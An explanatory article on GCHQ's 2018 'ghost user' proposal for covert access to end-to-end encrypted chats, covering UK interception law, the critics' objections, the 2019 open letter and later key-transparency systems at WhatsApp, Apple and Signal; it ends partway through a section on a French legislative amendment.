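# GCHQ's "ghost user" proposal for encrypted chats and its lessons for oversight built into AI systems

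## Encrypted chats and GCHQ's proposal of November 2018

In November 2018, two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to give police and intelligence agencies access to encrypted messages. Under this "ghost user" proposal, the company that runs a messaging service would add a law-enforcement participant to a suspect's chat or call, and the app would hide that participant from everyone else in the conversation. In May 2019, a coalition of 47 companies, campaign groups and security experts asked GCHQ to abandon the idea. The episode may also offer lessons for newer proposals that would legally require AI systems to include means of access, inspection or shutdown.

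### Keys and the directory that hands them out

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a very large number, can unscramble it. Most messaging services use public-key cryptography, in which each device generates a pair of related keys: a public key that it shares freely and a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can use Bob's public key to scramble a message to him, but only his private key can unscramble it. In an end-to-end encrypted service, the private keys exist only on the participants' devices. The company carrying the messages cannot read them, so it cannot give the police readable copies, even if they have a warrant.

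Before Alice can write to Bob, though, her phone needs his correct public key. In earlier decades, people exchanged keys by hand, which was tedious and easy to get wrong. Today the provider runs an identity service, a directory that stores users' public keys and supplies them when a conversation begins. The *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019), the coalition's reply to the proposal, points out that iMessage, Signal and WhatsApp all work this way. Well over a billion people use those apps and trust the provider to deliver the correct keys and no others. If the directory supplies a stranger's key under Bob's name, Alice's phone will still encrypt her message, but with a key that lets the stranger read it.

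In some services the provider's servers also control who belongs to a group conversation. Even a chat between two people can work like a group conversation. Apple's iMessage treats each device on an account as a separate recipient, so if two people each have a phone and a tablet, the software handles their chat as a conversation among four parties.

Users have some protection against a directory that supplies a wrong key. Signal derives a long string of digits, called a "safety number" (a "security code" in WhatsApp), from the public keys of the two people talking. Alice and Bob can read the digits to each other over the telephone, and if they match, each has the other's correct key. If the number later changes, a key has changed, perhaps because Bob bought a new phone or because someone else's key has replaced his. Users can set the app to alert them to such changes. At the time, iMessage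 instead kept a set of public keys for each account, one per device, and the owner's existing devices displayed a notice when a new device was added. Group chats likewise announce a new member.

Few people compare the digits. The overwhelming majority, as the *Open Letter to GCHQ* acknowledges, rely on a reputable provider to get the keys right, and GCHQ's proposal depends on that reliance.

### Earlier disputes over access

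By 2018, governments had been looking for a way around strong encryption for about 25 years. One early answer was key escrow, in which a trusted body holds a spare copy of every key and releases it when the law allows. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration promoted a version of this with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held the spare keys. Meyer (2019) recalled in *British Spies Tried to End Tech's Encryption Debate* that the technical basis of the scheme turned out to be insecure.

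The next famous dispute came in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's help getting into a locked iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shootings of December 2015. Apple refused, arguing, in Meyer's summary, that changing its software for investigators would make hundreds of millions of customers less secure. The case ended without a ruling on that point after the FBI found another way into the phone.

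In Britain the dispute over encryption was mostly about messaging. It intensified during the Islamic State attacks, when reports claimed that Khalid Masood had sent WhatsApp messages two minutes before he drove into a crowd on Westminster Bridge in March 2017. Parliament had by then passed a law affecting what messaging companies could be made to do.

### Warrants and technical capability notices

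The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 deals separately with permission to intercept a person's messages and with a company's ability to carry the interception out.

To get permission, an agency applies to a Secretary of State, a senior government minister, for a targeted interception warrant. The minister may issue it if he or she considers it necessary and proportionate, but a Judicial Commissioner must then approve the decision. Computer Weekly reported that about 15 serving and recently retired senior judges would fill this role. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality using the principles a court applies in judicial review, and must give written reasons for a refusal. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the system, calls this two-stage approval the "double lock" in its *Authorisations*. In an emergency, such as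 an immediate threat to life, the minister can issue the warrant first, and a commissioner may quash it afterwards. The arrangement was new when the GCHQ officials wrote their essay. On 6 December 2018, a week after the essay came out, IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018) announced that the double lock covered all warrants.

A warrant is of little use against a company that has no means of complying. The Act lets the minister issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the ability to help with future warrants. The notice does not itself authorise anyone to read anything. As with a warrant, the minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The minister must also consult the company beforehand and weigh the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and the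 technical feasibility. The power extends to companies outside the United Kingdom.

What a notice can demand depends on a second document, *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. For interception, a notice can oblige a company to:

- intercept a target's communications and hand over the results within one working day of receiving a warrant, and as near to real time as is reasonably practicable;
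- supply the content in intelligible form, and remove encryption that the company itself has applied, again where reasonably practicable;
- maintain enough capacity to intercept one in every 10,000 of its British users at the same time;
- tell the government in advance about planned changes to the service.

Under the capacity requirement, an app with 40 million British users would have to be able to intercept up to 4,000 people at once. Services with 10,000 customers or fewer are exempt from the interception duties.

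Government guidance, the *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), treats the duty to remove encryption as a duty to keep the ability to remove it when a warrant arrives, and limits that duty to protection that the company or its contractor has applied. It is debatable how this applies to an app whose encryption runs on the user's own phone, with keys the company never holds. A ghost user would partly avoid that question, because the provider would leave the encryption in place and add a recipient.

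A company that receives a notice must comply with it and must not disclose its existence without the minister's permission. The government can enforce both duties in court. The company may refer the notice back to the minister for review, and need not comply with the disputed part during the review. In 2024, Parliament added a requirement that the company not make any change to the service during the review that would reduce its ability to assist with warrants. A notice also now lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds to it.

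### The essay of 29 November 2018

Levy and Robinson (2018) set out the proposal in two paragraphs of *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, an essay on Lawfare, an American website about national security law. They wrote as representatives of both halves of GCHQ's work. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, and Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, or codebreaking. They complained that governments and companies had been arguing heatedly about abstractions, and said the debate needed technical detail.

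The essay concerns "exceptional access" to mass-market, end-to-end encrypted services. It defines exceptional access as access to a user's data that a government authorises for a particular target and obtains with the service provider's help. It does not address how investigators find out which services and accounts a suspect uses, and it treats access to a seized, locked phone, the problem in the Apple case, as a separate question that might be harder.

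Most of the essay is an account of six principles that the British government intended to apply to any such access:

1. The government will seek access only where it has a legitimate need, legal authority and no less intrusive way to proceed.
2. Investigators' methods have to evolve with technology.
3. Even with a legitimate need, investigators cannot expect access every time.
4. Targeted access must not give governments unfettered access to user data.
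5. Access must not fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users.
6. Transparency is essential.

Levy and Robinson qualified several of these principles. Under the first, a provider should check that a valid authorisation exists but should not judge the merits of the case. Under the second, they asked companies not to knowingly remove access that is useful to investigators when doing so brings customers no real benefit. On the third, they conceded that some services might have no proportionate solution, though they expected such cases to be rare. They explained the fifth as a promise not to ask a provider for something fundamentally different from what it already does to run its business. For the sixth, they wanted peer review of any design and probably some form of public audit, so that people could see how often the authorities used it.

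The fourth principle rules out key escrow on the Clipper model. They wrote that a government-controlled key able to unlock any user's data would be "a catastrophically dumb solution". They wanted a person at the company to take part in carrying out every request, because a step that needs a person's attention is hard to repeat for millions of users.

Levy and Robinson also argued against having the police hack the suspect's phone, an alternative that many opponents of escrow prefer. British law already permits this under the name of equipment interference, but an agency that relies on it needs a stock of security flaws that the manufacturer does not know about and so has not repaired. Technology companies and privacy groups press governments to report the flaws they find so that everyone's phone gets the repair, and a government cannot both report a flaw and keep it for hacking. They added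 that heavy official demand would probably feed a shady market in which anyone with money could buy the same tools. This is a good argument against relying only on hacking, which is what they set out to oppose. It does not show that hacking is worse than every scheme that would need a company's help, since that depends on the risks of the scheme.

### How a ghost would join a chat

According to the essay, the provider usually controls the identity system and so decides "who's who and which devices are involved". It can therefore add a law-enforcement participant without announcing it, and everything remains end-to-end encrypted, with that participant as an extra end.

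Suppose that Alice is writing to Bob, who reads his messages on a phone and a laptop. Each of his devices has its own key pair. When Alice presses send, her app asks the identity service for Bob's public keys and receives two. It encrypts the message once to the phone's key and once to the laptop's, and the provider's servers deliver the copies. Alice's screen lists Bob's two devices. (Real apps vary in what they display, and their protocols are more elaborate, but the principle is the same.)

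Suppose the police obtain a warrant for Bob's messages and serve it on the provider. An employee checks that the authorisation is in order and adds a third public key to the list for this conversation. The matching private key is on a police computer. The next time Alice writes, her app receives three keys and encrypts the message once with each. The servers deliver the third copy to the police, who decrypt it with their private key, as Bob does with his. Alice's screen still shows two devices. Nobody has broken a cipher or taken a private key from Alice or Bob. Garcia's *U.K. proposal to 'Bcc' law enforcement on messaging apps threatens global privacy* compares this to the blind copy line of an email, which fairly describes what Alice would and would not see.

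The provider could do much of this on its own servers, but keeping the users' screens showing only two devices would be harder. Apps of the time were built to warn users when a device or person was added. An unmodified iMessage would notify Bob of a new device on his account, and an unmodified group chat would announce that somebody had joined. A safety number that included the third key would change. These warnings come from software on the users' own phones, so the provider would have to rewrite the app to suppress them on command.

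Levy and Robinson accepted this, describing it as suppressing a notification on the target's device and possibly on the devices of the people the target talks to. They observed that apps are only software and that companies update them all the time. The notification would be suppressed on only a few phones, but the code to suppress it would probably have to go to every user, because providers do not normally send one version of an app to suspects and another to the rest of their customers. A provider that could reliably do so would have little need for a ghost user, since it could send the suspect an app that copied his messages directly.

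An app's exposure depended on who controlled its membership lists. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who had discussed the idea with both officials that summer, judged in 2018 that WhatsApp and iMessage both seemed vulnerable. Those providers' servers had substantial control over who belonged to a conversation, so a new member could be added without an invitation from anyone in it. Signal had moved group management into the encrypted messages themselves. A request to add someone had to come from an existing member's device, and the other devices could verify it, so the server could not forge one. Green called Signal only somewhat hardened. Its servers still supplied users' public keys, and the safety number protected only users who checked it. Providers have since made hidden keys harder to add.

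### The comparison with telephone tapping

Levy and Robinson defended the ghost user by comparing it to the oldest form of wiretap. For more than a century, they wrote, police have listened to calls by attaching crocodile clips to a telephone line. Digital exchanges later replaced these with "virtual" clips, a function that copies the call. Many early digital exchanges did this through their conference-calling feature, with the telephone company adding the police to the call as a silent extra party. A ghost user is nearly the same thing on a chat server.

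The strongest argument for the ghost is that it adds nothing to the power of the state. Elected ministers and judges already authorise interception, and the public has lived with it for generations. The company would add a ghost to one target's chats at a time, under a warrant, much as a clip is attached to a single phone line. The ghost picks up what people say after it arrives and cannot unlock earlier messages. There is no master key for a thief to steal. Users do not have to trust anyone new, because they already depend on the provider to tell their phones whose keys are whose, and a dishonest provider could abuse that position today. On this view, end-to-end encryption disturbed a long-standing arrangement, and the ghost would restore it for the few people named in warrants.

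The comparison with a telephone tap describes well what the police would receive, but it is less accurate about what the customer has been promised. A silent tap did not make a telephone show anything false, because telephones never displayed a list of who was on the line. Messaging apps do display such a list, and some people choose an app because of it. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether this difference matters enough to defeat the analogy.

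### A starting point for discussion

The officials wrote that their outline was "just to start discussion" and needed more detailed work by experts who would criticise one another. They did not specify a protocol or a particular app, explain how an altered app would verify an instruction to stay silent, or name a legal power that would compel a company to build such an app. A technical capability notice is the obvious candidate, but six months later the signatories of the *Open Letter to GCHQ* still found it unclear which authority the government would use. When they rejected the idea, Levy replied, in a statement that Meyer quoted, that the "hypothetical proposal was always intended as a starting point for discussion".

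Some newspapers and websites described a much broader scheme than the one proposed. Byline Times' *GCHQ's 'Ghost User' Designed to Spy on Encrypted Communications* (2019) asked readers to imagine another person examining every private message they sent, and reported that the two officials wanted a law-enforcement official as a third party "to every communication". This is wrong, because the essay is about targeted access, and a system that copied everyone's messages would violate its fourth principle. MacRumors (2019) wrote that services would have to send a message to a third recipient as well as the intended one, but its summary left out that this would happen only to targets. ITPro's *Tech industry bands together to oppose GCHQ snooping* said the agency planned to "embed itself in every encrypted messaging service in the UK". That also overstates the case, but it comes closer to a real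 concern, which is that the software that could hide a ghost would have been on the phone of every user of any app that adopted the scheme, even though a ghost would have read the messages of relatively few people.

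## The objections and the open letter, December 2018 to May 2019

Security specialists began publishing replies within weeks, and several started with thanks. Green and Schneier both rejected the ghost user, but Green was pleased that British officials, unlike their American counterparts, had offered something concrete enough to criticise. Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, called the essay a positive contribution for the same reason.

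### A weakness already under repair

A ghost user depends on the provider's power to change a list of keys or members without users finding out. Green's main objection was that providers already regarded this power as a security flaw, since a hacker could exploit it too, and were working to remove it. Signal had done so for group membership. Researchers had also published designs in which an identity service commits publicly to each user's keys, so that it cannot quietly change them. Green expected GCHQ's interest to speed up this work.

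Governments would then have to either allow the repairs, which would stop the ghost from working, or forbid them. Green feared they would forbid them. Once investigators relied on a flaw, he argued, the law would prevent companies from fixing it, and agencies like GCHQ would end up as the real designers of Apple's and Facebook's messaging systems.

GCHQ's best answer to Green is its own third principle, that investigators will not always get access. The government could let a service close the gap and treat the lost access as one of the exceptions. But Levy and Robinson expected exceptions to be rare, and the repairs Green described would suit almost any large messaging app. They also asked companies not to remove useful access where customers gain nothing, but these repairs would protect customers against a falsified directory. A government could ask for a repair that stops every secret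 key except one backed by a warrant. However, a public record of keys works by exposing every addition, so the provider would have to build an exemption into the record meant to reassure its users. Green's objection would apply even to an agency that never misused its powers, so it is hard to answer with better safeguards.

### What the telephone companies had promised

Susan Landau, a professor of cyber security and policy at Tufts University, admired the six principles and wanted American police to adopt them. In *Exceptional Access*, Landau (2018) was particularly struck that senior people at a signals intelligence agency had promised not to damage the trust between companies and their customers, but she objected that their proposal would damage it.

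She rejected the comparison with crocodile clips. A telephone company that let the police tap a line broke no commitment to its customers, because it had never offered them end-to-end encryption. A messaging company would have to alter its system to allow a silent listener, which the system was designed to prevent. Landau added that tapping used to require someone to be there in person, whereas software now controls interception and criminals can attempt it remotely. Schneier conceded that anyone could in principle have misused the old wires, but the telephone company's locked buildings kept most people out, and someone working at a junction box in the street was easy to see.

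The point about distance is the stronger of the two. A company's promise of privacy cannot exempt its customers from a lawful warrant, and GCHQ could reply that Parliament decides what companies may promise. But the company would then have to withdraw its promise, which is hard to reconcile with leaving its relationship with its users fundamentally unchanged.

Landau also thought the officials had understated the engineering work. Phones would have to negotiate keys with a hidden participant, and a more complex protocol is more likely to contain a mistake. The added complexity depends on the app. One that already encrypts each message separately for Bob's phone and laptop could encrypt it for a third device with little new code. The *Open Letter to GCHQ* quoted Landau's warning but added in brackets that it depends on how the algorithm works, and that Apple had not published the code for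 iMessage.

The British government gave its fullest answer on this in December 2019, in *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office* (Squires, 2019), submitted to the United States Senate. Squires denied that every extra line of code is a vulnerability "waiting to be exploited". She saw the issue as the risk of a software change, which companies routinely manage through careful design and testing. That is fair in general, but this change would switch off a security warning, and an error in deciding who can switch it off would do more damage than an error in most other features.

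### An app that misinforms its user

Nate Cardozo of EFF, an American digital rights group, made the bluntest attack in January 2019. He wrote that in WhatsApp, both people's phones would have to hide the change of keys and display a false security code. (An app could also calculate the code from the two visible people's keys alone. The code would be correct but would no longer show that nobody else was reading.) Cardozo compared the result to a dormant wiretap in every user's pocket. He also believed the US Constitution would forbid such an order, because it protects companies from being forced to lie for the government.

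A provider might avoid an outright lie by never telling users who is in a conversation, but Schneier thought this amounted to lying.

GCHQ could fairly answer that covert investigation always involves deception. An undercover officer lies to suspects, and a telephone tap is useless once the target knows about it. If the app misled only the people named in warrants and those they talked to, Cardozo's objection would be hard to distinguish from an objection to secret surveillance in general. But the ghost would also affect people whom nobody is watching. Even if Alice's screen correctly showed that only Bob's two devices were receiving her messages, she could not rely on it, because it would look the same if the police were receiving them too.

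Cardozo and his colleague Seth Schoen argued in *Hacking the GCHQ Backdoor* that the target or an outsider could probably detect an active ghost (quoted in Schneier, 2019).

### Running the system worldwide

Jon Callas had built encrypted products at Apple and co-founded two companies that sold them, PGP Corporation and Silent Circle. He signed the open letter in May 2019 and set out his own case that July in a series for the American Civil Liberties Union. In *The 'Ghost User' Ploy to Break Encryption Won't Work*, Callas (2019) recalled an engineering department of about 100 people in which only three to five worked on the core security technology at any one time. The others worked on turning it into a product. He thought Levy and Robinson had described the easy part. A provider would also have to check authorisations from many legal systems, keep records for auditors, and reconcile demands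 from countries with conflicting laws.

These problems are real, but Callas did not estimate how large they are, and his examples do not fully support his judgment that they are "nearly insoluble." Large companies already handle legal demands from many countries for the data they hold. Squires pointed out that some of the biggest messaging services were not end-to-end encrypted at the time and could give investigators access without anyone calling them insecure.

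Deciding which governments may use the function is a harder problem. In *When You Have Data, They Will Come*, Callas (2019) predicted that China would demand the same access as Britain and threaten to shut out any company that refused, and that Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would follow. A ghost function would let governments that wanted to spy on dissidents ask the provider for access. Without one, they generally had to buy hacking tools, hope that the target's phone was vulnerable, and avoid detection by the researchers who expose such attacks.

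Levy and Robinson had anticipated this. They did not want companies to judge foreign governments one by one, and proposed that the countries whose laws govern the providers should set a minimum standard of privacy protection and oversight. Squires gave as a working example the agreement that Britain and the United States signed on 3 October 2019. It removes legal barriers to each country's agencies sending orders directly to providers in the other, provided the orders concern specific targets and serious crime and are open to independent review. She said an authoritarian state could never qualify for such an agreement.

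An agreement of this kind sets out whose orders a company may lawfully obey, but it does not stop China from making obedience a condition of doing business there. China could apply that pressure whether or not Britain ever asked for a ghost user. The British proposal would weaken the company's excuse for refusing, because once it had built the function, it could no longer reply that it would have to redesign its product to comply.

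### The letter of 22 May 2019

The Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, organised the joint response. The coalition sent it to GCHQ on 22 May 2019, with a copy to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford. It became public about a week later, on 29 May according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Companies and Experts Call on GCHQ to Abandon "Ghost User" Proposal*. The organisers' announcement, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (Franklin and Thompson, 2019), is dated 30 May and counts 47 signatories: 23 civil society organisations, seven technology companies and trade associations, and 17 individual experts. The list attached to the letter matches that count, but some newspapers and websites gave a higher one. Harris (2019) reported "more than 50" in *Tech giants fight spy agency's plan to eavesdrop on encrypted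 chats*.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp signed the open letter, as did Human Rights Watch, Liberty and Reporters Without Borders. Schneier and Callas were among the experts who signed. Green, Landau and the makers of Signal did not sign.

The signatories supported all six of GCHQ's principles and asked the agency to abide by them. They objected to the ghost user, starting with its effect on authentication, the process by which users confirm whom they are talking to. A ghost user would require the provider to deliberately give Alice's phone an unwanted key, which is close to what an attacker would do. The signatories were especially worried about journalists, who need to protect their sources. They also feared that researchers would have less reason to improve authentication if governments could order companies to bypass it.

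Their next concern was that a coding error in the rewritten app could expose every user, since all of them would receive it. This is the letter's strongest argument because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. But nobody could say how likely such an error was, because there was no design to examine.

The letter's examples of deliberate abuse fit the ghost proposal less well. In 2016 a British court ruled that the intelligence agencies had been collecting bulk data unlawfully, because the public did not know the rules. The agencies later admitted that they had unlawfully held surveillance data on Privacy International, one of the signatories. In the United States, a former police officer discovered that 104 officers had looked up her driving licence record 425 times. The British and American cases show that officials misuse data they can search for themselves, whereas a ghost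 would need a warrant and the help of an employee at the company. The signatories also quoted a better example from Cindy Southworth of the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, who warned that offenders work in every profession, and that an abuser might have a job at an organisation with access, or the skill to break in.

Squires responded to the fear of break-ins by arguing that anyone who got deep enough into a company's central systems to read messages could probably also tamper with its identity service or its app's source code, so end-to-end encryption would not fully protect users from such an intruder. If so, a ghost function would add less risk, but it would still add some. An intruder who added a key to an ordinary app would set off warnings on users' phones unless they also managed to distribute an altered version of the app. An app with a ghost function would already include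 the means of silencing those warnings.

The signatories then argued that the proposal violated GCHQ's own principles, because a company could not hide participants from its users without fundamentally changing their trust in it. They warned that some people might stop installing updates and so miss fixes for unrelated flaws. A working group under President Obama had given this reason for rejecting software updates as a way to unlock encrypted devices. The signatories added that the few criminals concerned could move to products beyond the reach of British law. Levy and Robinson had written that they did not expect criminals simply to move once such a system became known, but neither side offered evidence about how criminals behave.

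On transparency, the signatories pointed out that the Investigatory Powers Act can prevent a company from revealing that it has received a demand to change its systems. GCHQ could fix much of this if a minister permitted disclosure and the government carried out the public audit that Levy and Robinson had suggested. People could then know that an app had a ghost function and roughly how many users it affected, even if the targets remained secret.

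### The Guardian's WhatsApp story

The signatories cited a mistaken newspaper story to show how quickly users might lose trust. In January 2017, the Guardian reported that WhatsApp had a backdoor through which others could read private messages. The story concerned what happened when a user changed phones or SIM cards and therefore got new keys. Landau explained that WhatsApp still delivered messages waiting for that user, and told the sender about the new keys only if the sender had turned on such notifications. Someone who had obtained the recipient's SIM card might therefore receive a few messages meant for the recipient. Signal instead checked the recipient before delivering waiting messages. WhatsApp had publicly documented its choice, which it made for reliability because many of its users often changed phones or SIM cards.

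More than 70 experts wrote to the Guardian to object. Mayhew (2017) reports in *Guardian Readers' Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article...* that the Guardian withdrew the word "backdoor" within eight hours but left much of the alarm in place. Five months later the readers' editor, Paul Chadwick, concluded that the story was overstated. He confirmed that a Turkish official had used it to discourage people from using WhatsApp, and that it had confused some activists who were switching to the app from a less secure one. He could not tell whether such effects were widespread. He declined to retract the whole story and had it amended instead, so the signatories were wrong to write that the Guardian had retracted it.

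The episode is good evidence that talk of a backdoor can push vulnerable people towards worse protection. It does not support the signatories' prediction that a real ghost function would cause a "widespread and permanent" loss of trust. It also gives GCHQ an argument, because the experts had defended a design that, by default, did not tell senders when a contact's keys changed, on the grounds that convenience was worth a small risk. Squires made a similar argument about companies that weaken security a little so that people can recover lost accounts. The important difference is that a careful WhatsApp user could turn the notifications on and trust them, while a ghost function would have to override that choice.

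### GCHQ's reply and the word "backdoor"

Levy answered the letter by email at the end of May. He told SecurityWeek that the proposal was hypothetical, that it was "pleasing to see support for the six principles" and that he welcomed feedback on how to apply them. He promised to keep talking to interested parties. In the statement, he did not address any of the objections, and he neither withdrew nor defended the ghost user proposal. The National Cyber Security Centre declined to brief the magazine.

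That September, Levy was still presenting the essay as a way to get a calmer, evidence-based discussion. Dunn (2019), in *GCHQ's real agent "Q"*, reported that Levy had repeatedly called it "monumentally dumb" for governments to ask for backdoors, because other countries' spies might open them too. His critics agreed, but thought he had asked for one himself. Cardozo considered "ghost" just another name for a backdoor, and Schneier thought the proposal was as dangerous as any earlier one. Squires replied that nothing the British government had ever requested could fairly be called a backdoor, a term she found ill-defined and unhelpful.

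Chadwick and Squires used the word "backdoor" differently. Chadwick had defined it as an intentional, secret way for third parties to read supposedly private messages. A ghost user largely fits that definition, although the government might announce that the function existed and keep only its targets secret. Squires took the word to mean unlimited access for governments or an opening for hackers. The essay ruled out unlimited access. Whether hackers could get in would depend on a design that nobody had written, so neither she nor her critics could yet show whether a ghost user was a backdoor by her definition.

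### Whether the proposal touches the encryption

Levy and Robinson claimed that a ghost user would not defeat "the end-to-end nature of the service" and that "you don't even have to touch the encryption". They were right that the cipher could stay unchanged, and someone eavesdropping on the mobile network would learn nothing new.

Landau thought the claim was still "a bit of a stretch", because the phones would have to agree on keys with an extra participant. Callas (2019), in *Adding a Ghost User to Our Encrypted Communications Is No 'Crocodile Chip'*, explained that each phone would need its own encrypted connection to the ghost and would have to store the ghost's key. The cipher would stay the same, but the software around it would have to handle the extra connections and keys.

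The claim that the service would remain end-to-end encrypted is much weaker. Alice relies on authentication, not the cipher, to know who can read her messages, and Schneier observed that the proposal would change authentication. The IETF's *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, a draft from a body that develops internet standards, lists the impossibility of third-party access among users' expectations. A ghost user would violate that expectation. If any hidden recipient counted as another "end", a provider could add itself to every conversation and still advertise end-to-end encryption.

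How much a user would lose depends on whether she compares security codes. If she never does, she already relies on the provider to supply the right keys, and she would lose the automatic notices of new devices and members. If she does, as a journalist protecting a source has good reason to, she would lose the one check that doesn't require trusting the provider.

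## Access demands and stronger apps, 2019 to 2026

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that any government has made a messaging company add a ghost user to a chat. Since GCHQ's proposal, the largest providers have begun closing the gap that a ghost user would exploit, as Green predicted. France and Britain have meanwhile tried other ways to access encrypted data.

### A public log of keys

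The main fix is key transparency. The provider records its directory of public keys in an append-only log, and users' apps and outside auditors check that it hasn't changed earlier entries.

The log relies on hashing, a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. Suppose a directory has four entries. The provider calculates a fingerprint for each entry, combines the four in pairs to make two more, and combines those two into a single fingerprint for the whole directory, called the root. To prove to Alice's phone that Bob's key is in the directory, the provider sends it Bob's entry and the two other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. If the phone gets the same root, Bob's entry is in the directory. In a directory of a billion entries, the proof needs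 only about 30 fingerprints.

Publishing the root commits the provider to every key in the directory at that moment. Suppose the provider then wants to give Alice's phone a police key under Bob's name. If it leaves the key out of the log, it cannot supply a proof, and Alice's app can warn her. If it puts the key in the log, Bob's phone can look up his entry and find a key that none of his devices created.

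The provider might instead keep two logs, and show Alice the one with the police key and Bob the one without it. Auditors make this difficult by confirming that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one and by signing a single version, so a phone can reject a log that lacks their signatures. The provider might also insert a false key, let Alice use it and then restore the right one. Yen (2026) explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* that to catch this, Alice has to look up Bob's key again later and compare it with the one she received earlier.

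### What WhatsApp, Apple and Signal have deployed

WhatsApp announced its log in April 2023 and has since made it available on Android phones and iPhones. Meta's *WhatsApp key transparency* (2023) explains why comparing security codes by hand was not enough. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and members would have to repeat some comparisons whenever anyone changed phones.

WhatsApp (2023) set out the details in a white paper that August. Every five minutes, its servers gather the latest key changes, add them to the log and publish a proof that the earlier entries are intact. WhatsApp keeps the proofs in storage that blocks deletion for at least five years, and anyone can check them. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, checks them as an outside auditor.

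The system had several limits at that stage. The app checked a contact's key only when the user opened that contact's information or encryption page. The log covered only the key of each account's main phone, so linked computers depended on other protections. A phone could look up its owner's current key but not the history of changes, so it could miss a false key that WhatsApp had already replaced. WhatsApp planned to add the history check and described the log as a supplement to comparing codes by hand. Meta launched a similar check for Messenger in November 2025, according to its *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025).

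Apple introduced iMessage Contact Key Verification in 2023, in test versions of iOS 17.2. Users have to turn it on, and Alice sees a warning about Bob's keys only if both have. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a design that relies more on users' own devices than WhatsApp's does. A user's devices share a signing key that Apple does not hold, and they use it to sign each device's public key. They also keep an encrypted device list, which Apple can neither read nor change, and compare it with the log. A hidden police device on Bob's account would lack the signature and be missing from his list. To detect a second log, phones include the log's fingerprint in a small percentage of encrypted messages and compare the fingerprints they receive.

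Apple's log was receiving more than two billion entries a week. At launch, the company audited the log internally while fixing bugs. It said it would give details of its plans for public auditing in 2024.

Signal added its log on 11 August 2026. The app checks its owner's entry automatically, but to check a contact, the user must tap a button on the safety number screen. This check works only if the app has the contact's phone number, which Signal hides by default. Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that audits the log unpaid, explains that the app requires recent signatures from three auditors: Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and Signal itself. A dishonest server could show two people different logs for at most a week before warnings appeared. Police could read many messages in that time, but they would probably be exposed if they listened for months.

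### How far this closes the gap

Green was right that providers would give up much of their power to change keys unnoticed, though WhatsApp's log came more than four years after the GCHQ essay and Signal's nearly eight. He also expected GCHQ's interest to speed up the work, but there is no evidence that it did. Meta traces WhatsApp's design to two academic systems, CONIKS and SEEMless, both published before the essay. Meta, Apple and Signal all present their logs as a defence against attackers who supply false keys. Green most feared that governments would forbid such fixes, but none is publicly known to have done so.

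The logs don't rule out a ghost user, because they record each account's keys but not the members of each group chat. If a provider's servers can add members to a group, they could add a police account whose key is correctly logged. The app would then have to hide the new member, as in the original proposal.

A more serious weakness is that the provider also writes the app that checks the log. Levy and Robinson had always assumed that the provider would alter its app. A government that could order a company to suppress the notice of a new device could also order it to make the check ignore one key. Key transparency therefore protects users against a falsified key directory but not against an altered app. People who use WhatsApp in a web browser have some protection from an extension that compares the code they receive with a fingerprint held by Cloudflare. This comparison could reveal a special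 version sent only to a suspect, but not a ghost function that WhatsApp had put in everyone's copy.

A ghost user is still technically possible but would be harder to hide. The provider would have to defeat checks on Bob's phone as well as Alice's, and break a feature it had advertised as proof that nobody else was listening. Researchers who reverse-engineer apps would also have more changes to find.

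### Intruders in telephone interception systems

The open letter's signatories feared that intruders would exploit a ghost function, as intruders have exploited interception systems in telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The exchanges came with an interception function for police use, but Vodafone had not bought the software that would have controlled and recorded its use. The intruders switched on the function directly and hid what they had done. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telephone companies. The hackers stole call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested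 under court orders.

The Greek case is the closer parallel to a ghost. It shows that a dormant interception function can be useful to an intruder, and that approval procedures offer no protection if the intruder can get around the software that enforces them. Involving a company employee in every request, as Levy and Robinson wanted, would stop an outsider only if the system could not add a ghost without the employee. The American case is weaker evidence. Ordinary calls are not end-to-end encrypted and the networks had been broken into more widely, so the hackers may not have needed the police systems to listen. Neither case shows how often such break-ins happen, or whether Apple or WhatsApp would protect a ghost function better than the telephone companies protected their interception functions.

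### France: readable messages by an unspecified method

In early 2025, the French Senate added Article 8 ter to a bill against drug trafficking. French law already required providers to hand over encryption keys, but providers of end-to-end encrypted services do not have them. The article would have required these providers to hand over readable data. The National Assembly's law committee deleted the article almost unanimously, and three deputies proposed identical amendments to restore a narrower version.

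One of these was *Amendement n° 655* (Lefèvre, 2025), which would have given providers 72 hours to let authorised agents read messages whose collection had been approved in advance. Providers could not have cited technical or contractual obstacles as grounds for refusing, and a company that habitually refused could have been fined up to 2% of its average worldwide turnover. The amendment did not prescribe a method, but it required that any method leave the encryption service unharmed and prevent anyone except the authorised agents from gaining access.

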